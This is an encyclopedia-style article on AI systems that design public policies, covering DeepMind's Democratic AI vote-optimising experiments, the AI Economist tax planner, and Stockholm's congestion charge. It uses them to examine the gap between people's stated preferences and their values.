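# AI-generated policy proposals and the risks of optimising for stated preferences

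## How a policy becomes something an AI can optimise

AI-generated policy proposals are public rules, such as taxes, charges and voting procedures, that an AI system has designed or drafted. Some of these systems search for a rule by trying many versions and adjusting it in whatever direction raises a score. Somebody has to choose the score, and one proposal is to use people's votes or other statements of what they want. The best-known attempt is Democratic AI, a set of experiments published in 2022 in which an AI system designed a rule for sharing out money in a game and the players voted on it. Researchers draw on economics, machine learning and political philosophy to argue over whether a rule found this way serves what people value.

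### Mechanisms, and an auction in which honesty pays

Economists use the word *mechanism* for a set of rules that turns what people do or report into an outcome. For example, a tax schedule turns incomes into tax bills, and a voting rule turns ballots into a winner. In *mechanism design*, the designer starts with the outcome she wants and looks for rules that would produce it, given that people will respond to the rules in their own interest. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep mechanism design* that this is hard because preferences are private and people may misreport them.

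Suppose a city sells a single licence by sealed bids. If the highest bidder pays what she bid, every bidder has a reason to bid less than the licence is worth to her. If the city instead fixes the price beforehand and gives the licence to whoever claims to value it most, every bidder has a reason to exaggerate. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to understate or exaggerate what the licence is worth to them.

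Suppose a licence is worth 100 to a firm. If the firm bids 100 and the best rival bid is 70, it wins, pays 70 and is 30 better off. Bidding 120 would change the result only if the best rival bid fell between 100 and 120, and the firm would then win but pay more than the licence is worth. Bidding 80 would change the result only if the best rival bid fell between 80 and 100, and the firm would then lose a licence it could have had at a profit. The firm's bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays, so it can do no better than bid what the licence is worth to it.

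This guarantee rests on strong assumptions, including that each firm knows what the licence is worth to it and that the firms do not collude. It also serves one particular aim, getting the licence to whoever would pay most for it. A city that wanted to raise as much revenue as possible, or to favour small firms, might need a different auction, and the city cannot use a theorem to decide which aim to have. The designer chooses the *objective*, the quantity she tries to make as large as possible, before the mathematics starts.

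Proofs of this kind are available only for very simple problems. Tacchetti and colleagues note that economists have only partly solved even the case of two bidders and a bundle of two items. Tax systems and public services are far more complicated, which is the main reason for using a machine to do the search.

### Searching for a rule, and writing one

*Reinforcement learning* is the usual method of search. For example, a system might design a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the busy part of a city at busy times. It proposes a list of tolls, one for each half-hour of the day. Simulated drivers respond by paying, taking the bus or staying at home, and a formula turns the result into a single number, the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the system's internal settings to make lists like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats thousands or millions of times.

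The purpose of the charge enters this loop only through the reward. If the reward is simply the fall in the number of cars, the search will drift towards a toll so high that nobody drives in at all, which no city council has in mind when it talks about reducing traffic. (The vocabulary can confuse here. In reinforcement learning a "policy" is an agent's way of behaving at a given time, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) defines it. In what follows the word keeps its ordinary meaning of a public rule.)

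Using people's votes as the reward is difficult in practice because people are slow and expensive and cannot vote a million times. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, training with people directly in the loop is rarely feasible. The Democratic AI team instead recorded people playing and voting, trained neural networks to imitate them, and trained the system using these networks, called *virtual players*.

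A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces policy differently. Its developers train it to continue text and then tune it, usually on people's judgements of which of its answers are better. A mayor who asks one for a congestion charge gets a few paragraphs or a draft by-law, but nobody has told the model to maximise votes for the charge or anything else about it. The model was tuned to give answers that people rate highly, and they may rate a draft highly for reasons unrelated to traffic. If somebody has the model write five hundred drafts and keeps the one that scores best in a poll, they are again optimising for an explicit objective, because choosing among drafts is also a search.

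### What one resident wants from a congestion charge

A vote or a poll answer is a *stated preference*, what a person says she wants. Economists often favour the *revealed preference*, what her choices suggest she wants. Philosophers add the *informed preference*, what she would want if she had the relevant facts and time to reflect. Stockholm's congestion charge shows how much the three can differ.

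*The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) describes the city's rule for charging drivers. Eighteen charging points ring the inner city, and a driver pays the equivalent of one to two euros per crossing, depending on the time of day, up to six euros a day. Nights, weekends and the month of July are free. The city tested the charge for seven months from January 2006, aiming to cut car traffic across the ring by 10 to 15%. Traffic fell by about 22%, and in a referendum that September, 53% of voters chose to keep the charge.

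Eliasson's companion paper, *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (2014), compares six public opinion surveys from 2004 to 2011, each of which sampled different people. In 2005, before the trial, only 34% of people with a view said they would vote for the charge, and 84% of car owners said it would not change how often they drove across the ring. After the charge began, private car trips across the ring fell by around 30%, but people's own accounts of their driving added up to a fall of only 5 to 10%. Eliasson estimates that people did not notice about three quarters of the reduction in their own driving.

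So her answer and her behaviour already disagree, and her behaviour doesn't simply correct her answer. It shows that some of her trips were not worth two euros to her, but not whether she thinks the city should charge two euros, because people can adapt sensibly to a rule they would rather abolish.

By 2007 support had risen to 65%, and by 2011 to 68%. Even among drivers who paid often, it rose from a low of 15% to 53%. Eliasson's figures count against treating people's later answers as informed preferences, formed by trying the charge and learning that it worked. Belief in the charge's benefits rose only a little when it started and by 2010 had fallen back to roughly the level of 2004, while support stayed high. Among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, the share in favour more than tripled from its lowest point. He thinks it more likely that people with no settled view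 of a new policy judge it by something familiar that it resembles. On this account, they disliked the charge while it looked like a tax or an attack on drivers. It came to look like ordinary traffic management once all the parties had accepted it and the revenue was going to a new road. He also allows that people may simply resist change, first the introduction of the charge and then its removal.

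Support for congestion charges does not always grow. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, an OECD working paper, reports that support fell slightly after Stockholm and Gothenburg revised their systems. New York began charging drivers nine dollars to enter lower Manhattan in January 2025. Nearly six months later, Siena College (2025) found that voters statewide favoured scrapping the toll by 44 to 37%, although more city voters wanted to keep it than to end it.

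So none of these surveys measured the resident's informed preference, which is what she would say if she knew how far traffic had fallen and that she had given up trips without missing them, and had thought about who pays and where the money goes. Anyone who wants to use that preference has to estimate it, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* points out that this means applying a corrective filter to the preferences people show. Somebody has to decide what the filter removes. Even a well-informed person can want to harm herself or others, so full information would not make every preference acceptable.

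### From values to the winning policy

Behind any of these preferences stand *values*, the things a person holds to be important: clean air, freedom to move about, fairness to people with little money, promises kept. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences out of values and reasons, so that a preference is at best a *proxy* for them, a measurable thing standing in for the thing that matters. An AI system that optimises votes is working at several removes from values:

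values → preferences → expressed votes → a model of those votes → the policy that scores best on the model

Each arrow replaces one thing with another that is easier to handle, and something can go missing at each.

**From values to preferences.** Replacing values with preferences discards people's reasons. Stockholm's mayor had promised before the 2002 election that there would be no road tolls, but her party then agreed to them to secure the Green party's support for a national government. A resident could vote no because she minded the toll, thought it unfair to the poor, or minded the broken promise. A cheaper toll might satisfy her if she minded the toll, but not if she minded the broken promise, yet her preference would be the same "no" in each case. Preferences can also change while values stay the same. Hess and Börjesson (2019) surveyed four cities in Sweden, Finland and France and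 concluded that the rise in support after a charge begins is not mainly due to a change in people's underlying attitudes, which are about as close to values as such a survey gets. Some preferences are also poor evidence of what a person values, because she has adapted to having little and no longer asks for more. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI developers for replacing values with preferences whenever they tune a model on people's choices and treat the result as alignment with human values.

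**From preferences to expressed votes.** A vote depends on the wording of the question and on who gets to answer it. In June 2026 pollsters asked 500 Massachusetts voters whether they would be willing to pay to drive into downtown Boston if there was less traffic, and 69% said no. A newspaper reporter took this as a blow to congestion pricing. Streetsblog Massachusetts, in *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026), objected that the question concerned the respondents' own trips: someone who always takes the train would answer no and might still favour the charge. The outlet campaigns for such policies, but on this point it is plainly right. In New York, two polls of city residents released within a week of each other in March 2025 gave opposite results, according to TollRoadsNews, in *MTA Congestion Pricing Has Gained More Acceptance According To New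 Poll* (2025): 42 to 35% for the toll in one, 54 to 41% against it in the other. As for who answers, some of Stockholm's suburbs held referendums of their own in 2006, and if one adds their votes to the city's, the charge lost. (Only suburbs where polls already showed a majority against it had held one.)

A ballot also records a mild preference and a desperate one as the same mark. A second-price auction gives bidders no reason to misreport their preferences, but this is not true in general of other ways of collecting preferences. Voters choosing between two options have no reason to misreport, but with three or more they sometimes do. People who know that their answers will train a future rule may also answer strategically to influence that rule.

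**From votes to a model of votes.** A common way to model choice assumes that people usually, though not always, pick what they like better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the standard formula, under which the probability that a person makes choice $c$ is

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $U$ is the person's utility, which measures how much she likes the result, $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she follows her preferences. If two policies differ by one unit of utility and $\beta$ is 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0, she chooses at random. Only the product of $\beta$ and $U$ affects the prediction, so her votes alone cannot distinguish a voter who cares a great deal but votes erratically from one who cares little but votes consistently. Reversing the signs of both also leaves the predictions unchanged,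 though the formula then describes someone who reliably picks what she likes least.

Virtual players avoid this problem because they copy votes without inferring a utility behind them. But the people they imitate were living under an earlier rule, and the designer wants to know how people would respond to a new one. Tacchetti and colleagues add that imitation misses changes that depend on everyone changing their behaviour at once, such as the jump in telephone ownership once enough people had one.

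Stockholm shows that such models can be accurate about driving and unreliable about votes. A standard transport model, using travel times and costs, forecast a 16% fall in traffic across the ring during charging hours, and the measured fall was 20%. The model predicted people's driving better than they did. No comparable model predicted their votes. A vote model fitted to the 2005 survey would have predicted 34% support for the charge, and a system maximising votes would have rejected it for almost any alternative. The same model fitted two years later would have predicted 65% support for much the same charge.

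A model that predicts votes can be accurate for most policies and badly wrong for a few. A search for the policy with the highest predicted support tends to find ones the model overrates, because their scores look the same as those of policies people would love. This is one form of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* warns more generally that a proxy may be almost right and its optimum may still be disastrous by the standard that matters.

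How much is lost depends on the case. Very little is lost in the auction, because the firm's interest in the licence is assumed to be a sum of money, the rules make an honest bid the best one, and nobody needs a model of the bidders. A public policy starts with none of these advantages, so its designer has to create each one.

Researchers disagree about what an AI that proposes policies should optimise. Some would have it optimise votes, and others measured outcomes such as income and equality. A third group would have AI draft what people can agree on after deliberation, and a fourth would stop treating preferences as the target. They disagree on four points: whether a measure of preferences stays reliable once an AI optimises for it, whether a proposer can win by changing the voters, whether results from games apply to government, and who has authority over an institution that an AI designed.

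## The case for optimising votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) propose training AI systems to optimise for majority votes instead of values chosen by researchers. They argue that people have different ideas of a fair society, and that economists and political scientists often cannot agree on which rules would produce one. A researcher who builds her own definition of fairness into an AI system is therefore taking a side. They add that AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative of the wider population. Democracies already settle policy disputes by majority vote, and the team, most of whom worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wanted to use the same method to train AI systems.

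The same objection applies to objectives that look neutral. A designer who tells a system to maximise total income has decided that equality does not count, and adding a term for equality still requires the designer to decide how much it counts. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up project by much of the same team, criticises designers for often choosing such goals arbitrarily, without regard to what participants might prefer. A vote lets the people who have to live with the rule decide the trade-off.

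A search that scores rules by votes may also find one that nobody had proposed and that most people prefer to the familiar ones. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that a researcher working by hand can test only the rules she has thought of, while a neural network can explore an almost unlimited range.

In a post on DeepMind's website, Koster and colleagues also suggest that a system that learns directly from "stated preferences (or votes)" may be less likely to learn unsafe or unfair policies. The team acknowledges that a majority can vote for an unfair rule, which makes this step weaker than the others.

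### Four players and a shared fund

The team tested the idea on an old political question, how to divide money that people have made together. Four people play ten rounds of an online game. In each round, every player receives some coins, called an *endowment*, and privately decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a mechanism divides it among the four. One player, the *head player*, receives 10 coins a round. The other three, the *tail players*, receive equal endowments of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. Endowments stay fixed for the whole session, and the coins convert into real money, up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes of play.

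Koster and colleagues took three ways of dividing the fund from political philosophy and used them as baselines. Write $c_i$ for the number of coins that player $i$ contributes, $e_i$ for her endowment, $C$ for the total that all four contribute, and $y_i$ for her payout from the fund. The *strict egalitarian* rule gives everyone an equal share:

$$y_i = \frac{1.6\,C}{4}$$

The *libertarian* rule gives each player back her own contribution with its growth:

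$$y_i = 1.6\,c_i$$

The *liberal egalitarian* rule looks at the fraction of her endowment that each player contributed, $\rho_i = c_i/e_i$, and divides the fund in proportion to those fractions:

$$y_i = 1.6\,C \times \frac{\rho_i}{\rho_1+\rho_2+\rho_3+\rho_4}$$

This last rule reflects the view that people should be held responsible for their choices but not for how much they started with.

Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The head player puts in 5 and the tail players put in everything they have. The contributions add up to 17, so the fund grows to 27.2. The strict egalitarian rule pays each player 6.8. The libertarian rule pays the head player 8 and each tail player 6.4. The liberal egalitarian rule uses the fraction of their endowment that each player put in. These fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5, so the head player gets one seventh of the fund and each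 tail player gets two sevenths.

| Rule | Payout to head player | Head player's total, with the 5 coins she kept | Payout to each tail player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

If each player voted for the rule that left them with the most coins in this round, the head player would rank libertarian first and liberal egalitarian last. The three tail players would rank the rules in the opposite order, so liberal egalitarian would beat either rival by three votes to one.

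But players can change what they contribute. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player ends the round with 8.9 coins, when she could have kept all 10 by contributing nothing. If she stops contributing, the fund falls to 19.2 and each tail player gets 6.4, no more than under the libertarian rule. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a coin in the fund becomes 1.6 coins split four ways, so the person who gave it gets back only 0.4. Each player therefore does best by giving nothing and benefiting from what the others give, which economists call *free riding*. The libertarian rule makes contributing profitable for everyone, whatever the endowments, because each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution. But nothing is shared, and the richest player gains the most.

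Koster and colleagues watched 756 people play under these rules. Contributions fell over the ten rounds under strict egalitarian division and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tail players quickly learned to contribute when they had less than the head player, but her own contributions stayed flat, and she gave less when the others were poorer. The formula may explain this. If all four players contribute all their coins, the head player gets back 13.6 for her 10 when the tail players have 8 each, but only 8.8 when they have 4 and 6.4 when they have 2. To win votes, a rule has to please the three tail players without discouraging the head player, who has the most to contribute.

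### Training a rule to win votes

The team trained the virtual players, which are networks that imitate people, on 4,809 ten-round games from pilot studies. Each network takes in all four players' endowments, contributions and payouts, keeps a memory of earlier rounds, and outputs a probability for each number of coins its player might contribute next. This part of the model includes no assumption about why people contribute what they do.

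The virtual players' votes do rest on an assumption. The pilot studies had suggested that people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to their endowments, so the team used a *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability that a player votes for mechanism A over mechanism B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(R_A-R_B)}}$$

where $R_A$ is the player's payout divided by her endowment, added up over the ten rounds under A, and $R_B$ is the same sum under B. If the round above repeated ten times, a tail player's sum would be 19.4 under the liberal egalitarian rule and 17 under the strict egalitarian one, and she would vote for liberal egalitarian with a probability of 97%. The head player's sums would be 3.9 and 6.8, and her probability would be 2%. The number 1.4 sets how steep the curve is, and Koster and colleagues report that a wide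 range of values led to similar rules.

The formula counts what a player gets back from the fund, but not the coins she kept or any concern for the other players. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), a preprint of the study, checked the formula against the later human votes. It compared payout relative to endowment with absolute payout and the group's total contributions, and only the first predicted votes reliably against all four of the rules tested. It also found signs that factors missing from the formula influenced votes.

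The team wanted to test the AI system against the strongest available opponent. The three baselines differ in only two respects: how much a player's payout depends on her own contribution rather than the others', and how far the rule measures contributions relative to endowments. By varying these two settings, the team could produce the baselines and everything in between. They then held simulated elections among these rules, with the virtual players as voters. Liberal egalitarian beat every other rule, though it took only 53.3% of the vote against libertarian, and became the AI system's opponent.

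The system is a second neural network. It takes in each player's endowment and contribution for the current round and outputs four shares of the fund that add up to 1. At each training step, the computer played 512 games under the network's current rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, and the voting formula turned the pairs of games into 2,048 votes. The training procedure then adjusted the network to win more votes. Training ran for 10,000 steps and used about 20 million simulated votes.

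The team deliberately gave the network no memory, so a player's share depends only on what happens in the current round. The rule also treats all four seats alike. These limits keep the rule simple enough to draw as a chart.

Then the team recruited new people to test the result. Each group played ten practice rounds with equal division, then ten rounds under "referee" A and ten under "referee" B. One referee was the AI-designed rule and the other was a rival rule. The players knew from the practice rounds onwards that they would vote, but nobody told them how either referee worked. After voting, they played four more paid rounds. If three of the four players had voted for A, the group had a 75% chance of playing those rounds under A, so no player could gain by voting against her preference. The team fed data from earlier tests back into the virtual players and repeated the cycle until they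 had the rule they named the Human Centered Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM.

### How people voted

HCRM won more votes overall than every rival. The table gives its share of the human votes by the number of coins each tail player had, with the published totals in the last column. The bottom row is for a rule that the team trained without human data.

| Rival | 2 coins | 4 coins | 6 coins | 8 coins | 10 coins | All votes |
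|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 56.8% | 70.3% | 62.8% | 68.8% | 70.7% | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 62.2% | 66.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 59.8% | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 43.5% | 51.8% | 58.2% | 51.1% | 64.5% | 54.5% |
| Rational mechanism | 55.4% | 51.4% | 66.7% | 64.5% | 48.0% | 57.2% |

Two of these totals do not quite match the counts behind them, though neither difference changes which mechanism won. HCRM won 513 of 776 votes against strict egalitarian, which is 66.1%. Against liberal egalitarian, the counts in Koster and colleagues' preprint add up to 951 of 1,768 votes, or 53.8%, while the published version gives 951 of 1,744.

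HCRM convincingly beat strict egalitarian and libertarian, winning a majority against each at every level of inequality. Its lead over liberal egalitarian is much less secure. HCRM's best result against liberal egalitarian came when all four players had 10 coins. In that case the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, because dividing everyone's contribution by the same number changes nobody's share. In the four unequal cases combined, the vote was practically tied, with HCRM winning 711 of 1,396 votes (50.9%).

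Koster and colleagues acknowledge that HCRM had no reliable lead under the greatest inequality. They report a combined vote share of 47.4% for the groups in which tail players had 2 or 4 coins. This obscures HCRM's 43.5% share in the most unequal groups, where the virtual players had given it a slight majority. The team tested only whether HCRM did better than its rival, so the test could not have detected that it did worse. The shortfall might still be chance, because the 372 votes in the most unequal groups came from just 93 groups, and members of each group voted on a shared experience.

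The search therefore did about as well as the best hand-written rule when players started out unequal, and better when they started out equal. That is still an achievement for a system whose only goal was to win votes, although its designers had already identified the strongest rival and trained the system against it.

### What the search found

HCRM resembles the liberal egalitarian rule in that it pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. It differs mainly in giving almost nothing back to a player who contributes less than about half of her endowment. In the worked round, the head player put in 5 of her 10 coins, which is near this threshold. If she had put in only 2, she would have lost nearly all of them. The shares always add up to 1, so whatever one player forfeits goes to the others, and this pushes the head and tail players to compete in contributing.

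With equal endowments, the network learned to overpay generous contributors. Players had to work out the rule by playing, and Tacchetti and colleagues think the overpayment helped them discover sooner that contributing was profitable. This would explain how HCRM could beat the libertarian rule even where contributing everything was already profitable under that rule.

Koster and colleagues describe HCRM as a mixture of ideas from across the political spectrum, because it redistributes towards people who start with less and penalises people who do not contribute. They say it struck a favourable balance between a group's total earnings and how equally they were shared. They also conclude that people facing this kind of dilemma prefer rules that punish free riders.

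The votes support that last conclusion only in part. Players never read the rule and saw only their own payouts, so they may have liked the punishment or merely the larger fund that it produced. In questions after the vote, by far the best predictor of a player's choice was which referee she thought would make her better off. Her views on which was fairer, and on which would make everyone better off, also predicted her vote, but less strongly. Koster and colleagues infer that people voted mostly, though not entirely, out of self-interest. This weakens the claim that the system learned values from people, because its model of the voters captured only which payouts won their votes.

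People might have voted differently if somebody had explained the rules to them. Koster and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that people often choose differently when they read a description of their options than when they learn about them by experience.

### Rational players and human referees

If people only tried to make as much money as possible, the team could have skipped the pilot studies and worked out how people would behave. To test this, they trained the same kind of network with *rational players* in place of the virtual ones. A rational player knows exactly how the mechanism works and, after each round, shifts its contribution in whichever direction would raise its own return if the others did not change theirs. The rational players voted by the same formula as the virtual players, so the two sets differed only in how they contributed.

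The resulting rule, the *rational mechanism*, favoured the majority when endowments were unequal. It paid most of the fund to the tail players, who cast three of the four votes, and neglected the head player. This failed with real people because the head player soon stopped contributing. The group earned less than under HCRM, and the tail players were also worse off. Of the 736 people who tried both rules, 57.2% preferred HCRM. When endowments were equal, the two rules did about equally well, which suggests that the rational players were a reasonable model of people in that case.

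Koster and colleagues conclude that human data may be crucial for this kind of design. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that one particular model of self-interested players was a poor substitute for people when endowments were unequal. Tacchetti and colleagues describe another project in which researchers trained a rule for the same game on simulated players, who adapted quickly to each version of the rule while the rule itself changed slowly. The rule encouraged contributions both in simulation and among groups of real people playing for money. A better model of how players learn may therefore partly replace human data.

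The team also tested whether people trying to win votes could do as well as HCRM. They recruited 61 former players as referees and trained them for up to an hour. The referees played three practice games with virtual players, learned after each how many votes they had won, and then had a short refresher. In the real test, they divided the fund by hand each round and earned £2 for every vote. The endowments were 10, 4, 4 and 4, one of the hardest settings for HCRM. The team delayed HCRM's decisions to roughly human speed so that players would not favour it for being quick.

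HCRM won 62.4% of the votes (63.3% in the preprint). Koster and colleagues found that the human referees were less willing than HCRM to give the head player a low payout, and that they did not reward tail players enough for giving generously from the little they had. Unlike HCRM, the referees had the advantage of being able to remember how each player had behaved in earlier rounds.

This is good evidence that the search had found something not obvious to an ordinary player. It is weaker evidence that AI systems design better rules than people. The referees had three practice games and a refresher, while the network had trained on about five million games under its own rule. The referees were also improvising round by round, whereas anyone designing a tax or a benefit would write the rule in advance, test it and revise it. The liberal egalitarian rule is also a human design, and HCRM won only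 51.8% of the votes against it in this same setting.

### Starting from a random rule

Democratic AI still relied on its researchers to suggest the rules from which the training rival came and to decide what the virtual players voted on. HCMD-zero does not need researchers for either task. Balaguer and colleagues started from a network with random settings. They recruited groups of four, who played two games, both run by this network, and voted for the game they preferred.

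People never play exactly the same way twice, so players can have a reason to prefer one of two games with identical rules. In one game the head player might give generously from the start, so that the others follow and everyone earns more. If the players then vote for that game, their votes contain some information about what people like. The team trained one model to predict contributions and another to predict votes from the complete record of a game, without building in an assumption that payouts matter. The team then ran the mechanism against copies of itself in simulated elections and adjusted it to win more votes. They tried the improved version on new people, added their games to the data, and repeated the process.

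The team stopped after seven cycles, when the latest version no longer gained a worthwhile number of votes over earlier ones. By then they had spent about $40,000 and run 1,242 games with 1,656 people, roughly a quarter as many games as were used to train HCRM's virtual players. They needed fresh data in each cycle because people behaved differently as the mechanism changed. Models fitted to early games predicted later ones less and less well.

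The search produced a rule much like HCRM. It paid people according to their relative contributions, gave little to those who contributed little, and became stricter as training went on. For example, when the tail players have 8 coins and put in 2, and the head player puts in nothing, the fourth version gave the head player about 17% of the fund and the seventh gave her 6.1%. This second search arrived at a similar rule without training against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is perhaps the best evidence for the approach. It suggests that the result came from the votes rather than the choice of rival. But both projects used the same game, a similar network and the same kind of online participants, so their agreement is weak evidence about other settings.

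HCMD-zero won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. Balaguer and colleagues report a p-value below 0.06, which just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The two rules did about equally well at balancing a group's earnings against equality. Tacchetti and colleagues later wrote that the method had produced a mechanism more popular than strong baselines designed by people. The result makes that claim plausible but does not establish it, and the test involved only one baseline.

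Starting from nothing also means that people have to live under the unfinished versions, beginning with the random one. This does little harm in a game for a few pounds, but no city could begin by charging drivers random tolls and asking them which week they preferred. Balaguer and colleagues therefore say that the method suits only situations where it is safe to experiment. For real problems, they suggest restricting the possible rules beforehand, perhaps by training first on simulated data. Somebody would then have to decide which rules to exclude, which requires some of the judgement the method was meant to avoid.

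### What the team claims for the approach

By 2025 Tacchetti and colleagues, including Koster, Balaguer and Summerfield from the original team, were describing such AI systems as possible "intelligent institutions" that would propose new ways of organising how people interact. They say the research is still largely at the proof-of-concept stage and its mechanisms are not ready for real-world use. The original team rejected "AI government" and presented their method as a way to develop proposals for elected people to adopt or reject.

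They also concede that researchers who use votes must still make some choices about values, including whose votes to collect and how to add them up. In Democratic AI, the voters were people in Britain and the United States who had signed up to crowdsourcing websites, and each vote counted equally. The team put one better-off player with three worse-off ones in each unequal group, to match the way incomes are distributed in most societies. With three rich players and one poor player, the same procedure might well have found a rule that favoured the rich more. The case for optimising votes is therefore strongest where people already agree on who should have a vote and how much each vote should count.

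Tacchetti and colleagues add that a system trained on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and political leadership. Players in the game could choose between two referees but could not propose a third or try to persuade one another. The researchers hope language models will eventually help people reach agreement by talking as well as by voting.

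## The case for optimising measured outcomes

A vote records what people think of a rule, but they can be mistaken about how it affects them. The rival view is that a planner should optimise measured outcomes, such as people's incomes, how equal those incomes are, and whether a shared resource lasts. Economists have long designed taxes this way in theory. The total includes everyone's income, so harm to an outvoted minority counts against a rule, as does harm that appears long after the vote. Advocates of voting object that someone still has to choose which outcomes count.

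### A tax planner in a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to set income tax in a simulated economy called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten workers move around a grid collecting wood and stone. They can sell these to one another, or use one unit of each to build a house, which earns the builder between 10 and 30 coins depending on her skill. Every action takes effort. The less skilled workers learn to gather and sell, and the most skilled learn to buy materials and build, though nobody assigns them these roles.

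Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the simulation collects the tax and shares it out equally. The planner has data on what workers own and earn but not on how skilled they are. Real tax authorities have the same problem, because they cannot tell whether a person earns little through lack of skill or by choosing to work less.

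Both levels use reinforcement learning. The workers learn to maximise their own utility, which rises with coins and falls with effort, while the planner learns to maximise a measure of social welfare. Training both together is unstable. Whenever the planner changes the taxes, the workers' best behaviour changes, and a good tax can score badly until they adapt. Workers who meet high taxes before they have learned to earn may also stop working. The team therefore phased in the penalty for effort and then the taxes, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before letting the planner optimise. The planner failed to improve when it started too early.

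One of the team's two objectives multiplies equality by productivity:

$$W = \left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\right) \times \sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of workers and $C_i$ is the number of coins worker $i$ has. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality that equals 0 when everyone has the same amount. The first factor is 1 under perfect equality and 0 when one worker has everything. The other objective is a sum of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to workers with less money.

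Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with an economy without taxes, a schedule based on US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In its usual form, the formula sets the tax rate on the next coin earned at income $z$ to

$$T'(z) = \frac{1-g(z)}{1-g(z)+a(z)\,e}$$

where $g(z)$ is the value the planner puts on an extra coin for people earning more than $z$, compared with the average person, and $a(z)$ describes how quickly high incomes thin out above $z$. The *elasticity* $e$ measures how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. If $g$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 2, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a tax rate of 50%, and an elasticity of 1 gives 20%.

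In a much simpler economy, where each worker makes a single choice and nobody trades, the AI planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as the Saez formula, which is optimal there. In Gather-Trade-Build, with four workers in the main layout, it raised equality times productivity by 12% over the Saez taxes and the weighted sum of utilities by 8%. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The AI planner had the highest score in all six versions of the economy, although in one of them its lead over the US schedule was not statistically significant. The untaxed economy always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality.

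The formula fell short because it assumes that one person's response to a tax affects nobody else. In the simulation, a higher rate on the best builder's income led her to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the poorest workers lost income although the higher rate did not apply to them. A standard statistical estimate put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula performed best with a value of about 3. The team used the best value for each objective, so the AI planner outperformed a well-tuned formula. However, the team trained and scored the planner in the same economy, which gave it an advantage.

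### How the workers gamed the tax

The planner's tax schedule was odd. In the main four-worker economy, it put the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low rates on the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues write that the simulations are too complex for anyone to explain such schedules intuitively.

Workers with high incomes learned to exploit taxes of this kind by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax. If she earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second, she pays only 50. If the rates were swapped, steady earnings would incur 20 in tax and uneven earnings 50, so she would have no reason to shift her income. This fits the team's observation that workers did not shift their income this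 way under the US schedule, where rates rise with income.

Nobody had programmed the workers to do this, which counts in the method's favour because a planner trained against people who adapt can account for some of the ways they game the tax. The AI planner lost more revenue as gaming increased, but still collected the most overall. However, the workers could game the tax only in ways the simulation allowed. They could shift income between years, but could not hide it, hire accountants or emigrate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore treats the planner's advantage as conditional on the choice of welfare function and on people having no responses beyond those modelled.

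### A shared pool, tested on people

The workers in Gather-Trade-Build were all simulated, but several of the Democratic AI researchers later trained a planner to maximise outcomes and tested it on people. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a planner controls a pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner hands out some or all of the pool to four players. The players keep what they like and return the rest, which grows by 40% when it is returned. The pool cannot exceed 200 units, and if it falls to zero, it never recovers. When the planner hands out 100 units, the players have to return about 71 between them to keep the pool from shrinking. The planner was trained to maximise the total that the four players kept over 40 rounds.

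The team compared it with three simple rules, all given by one formula:

$$\text{share}_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

$R$ is the size of the pool and $c_i$ is what player $i$ returned in the last round. Setting $w=1$ gives every player an equal share, $w=0$ makes shares proportional to what players returned, and $w=0.5$ mixes the two.

In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule. Under equal sharing, free riding usually led to collapse, and only 5% of games ended with all four players still taking part. Proportional sharing kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players. A player who once returned nothing received nothing from then on, so they could not contribute again.

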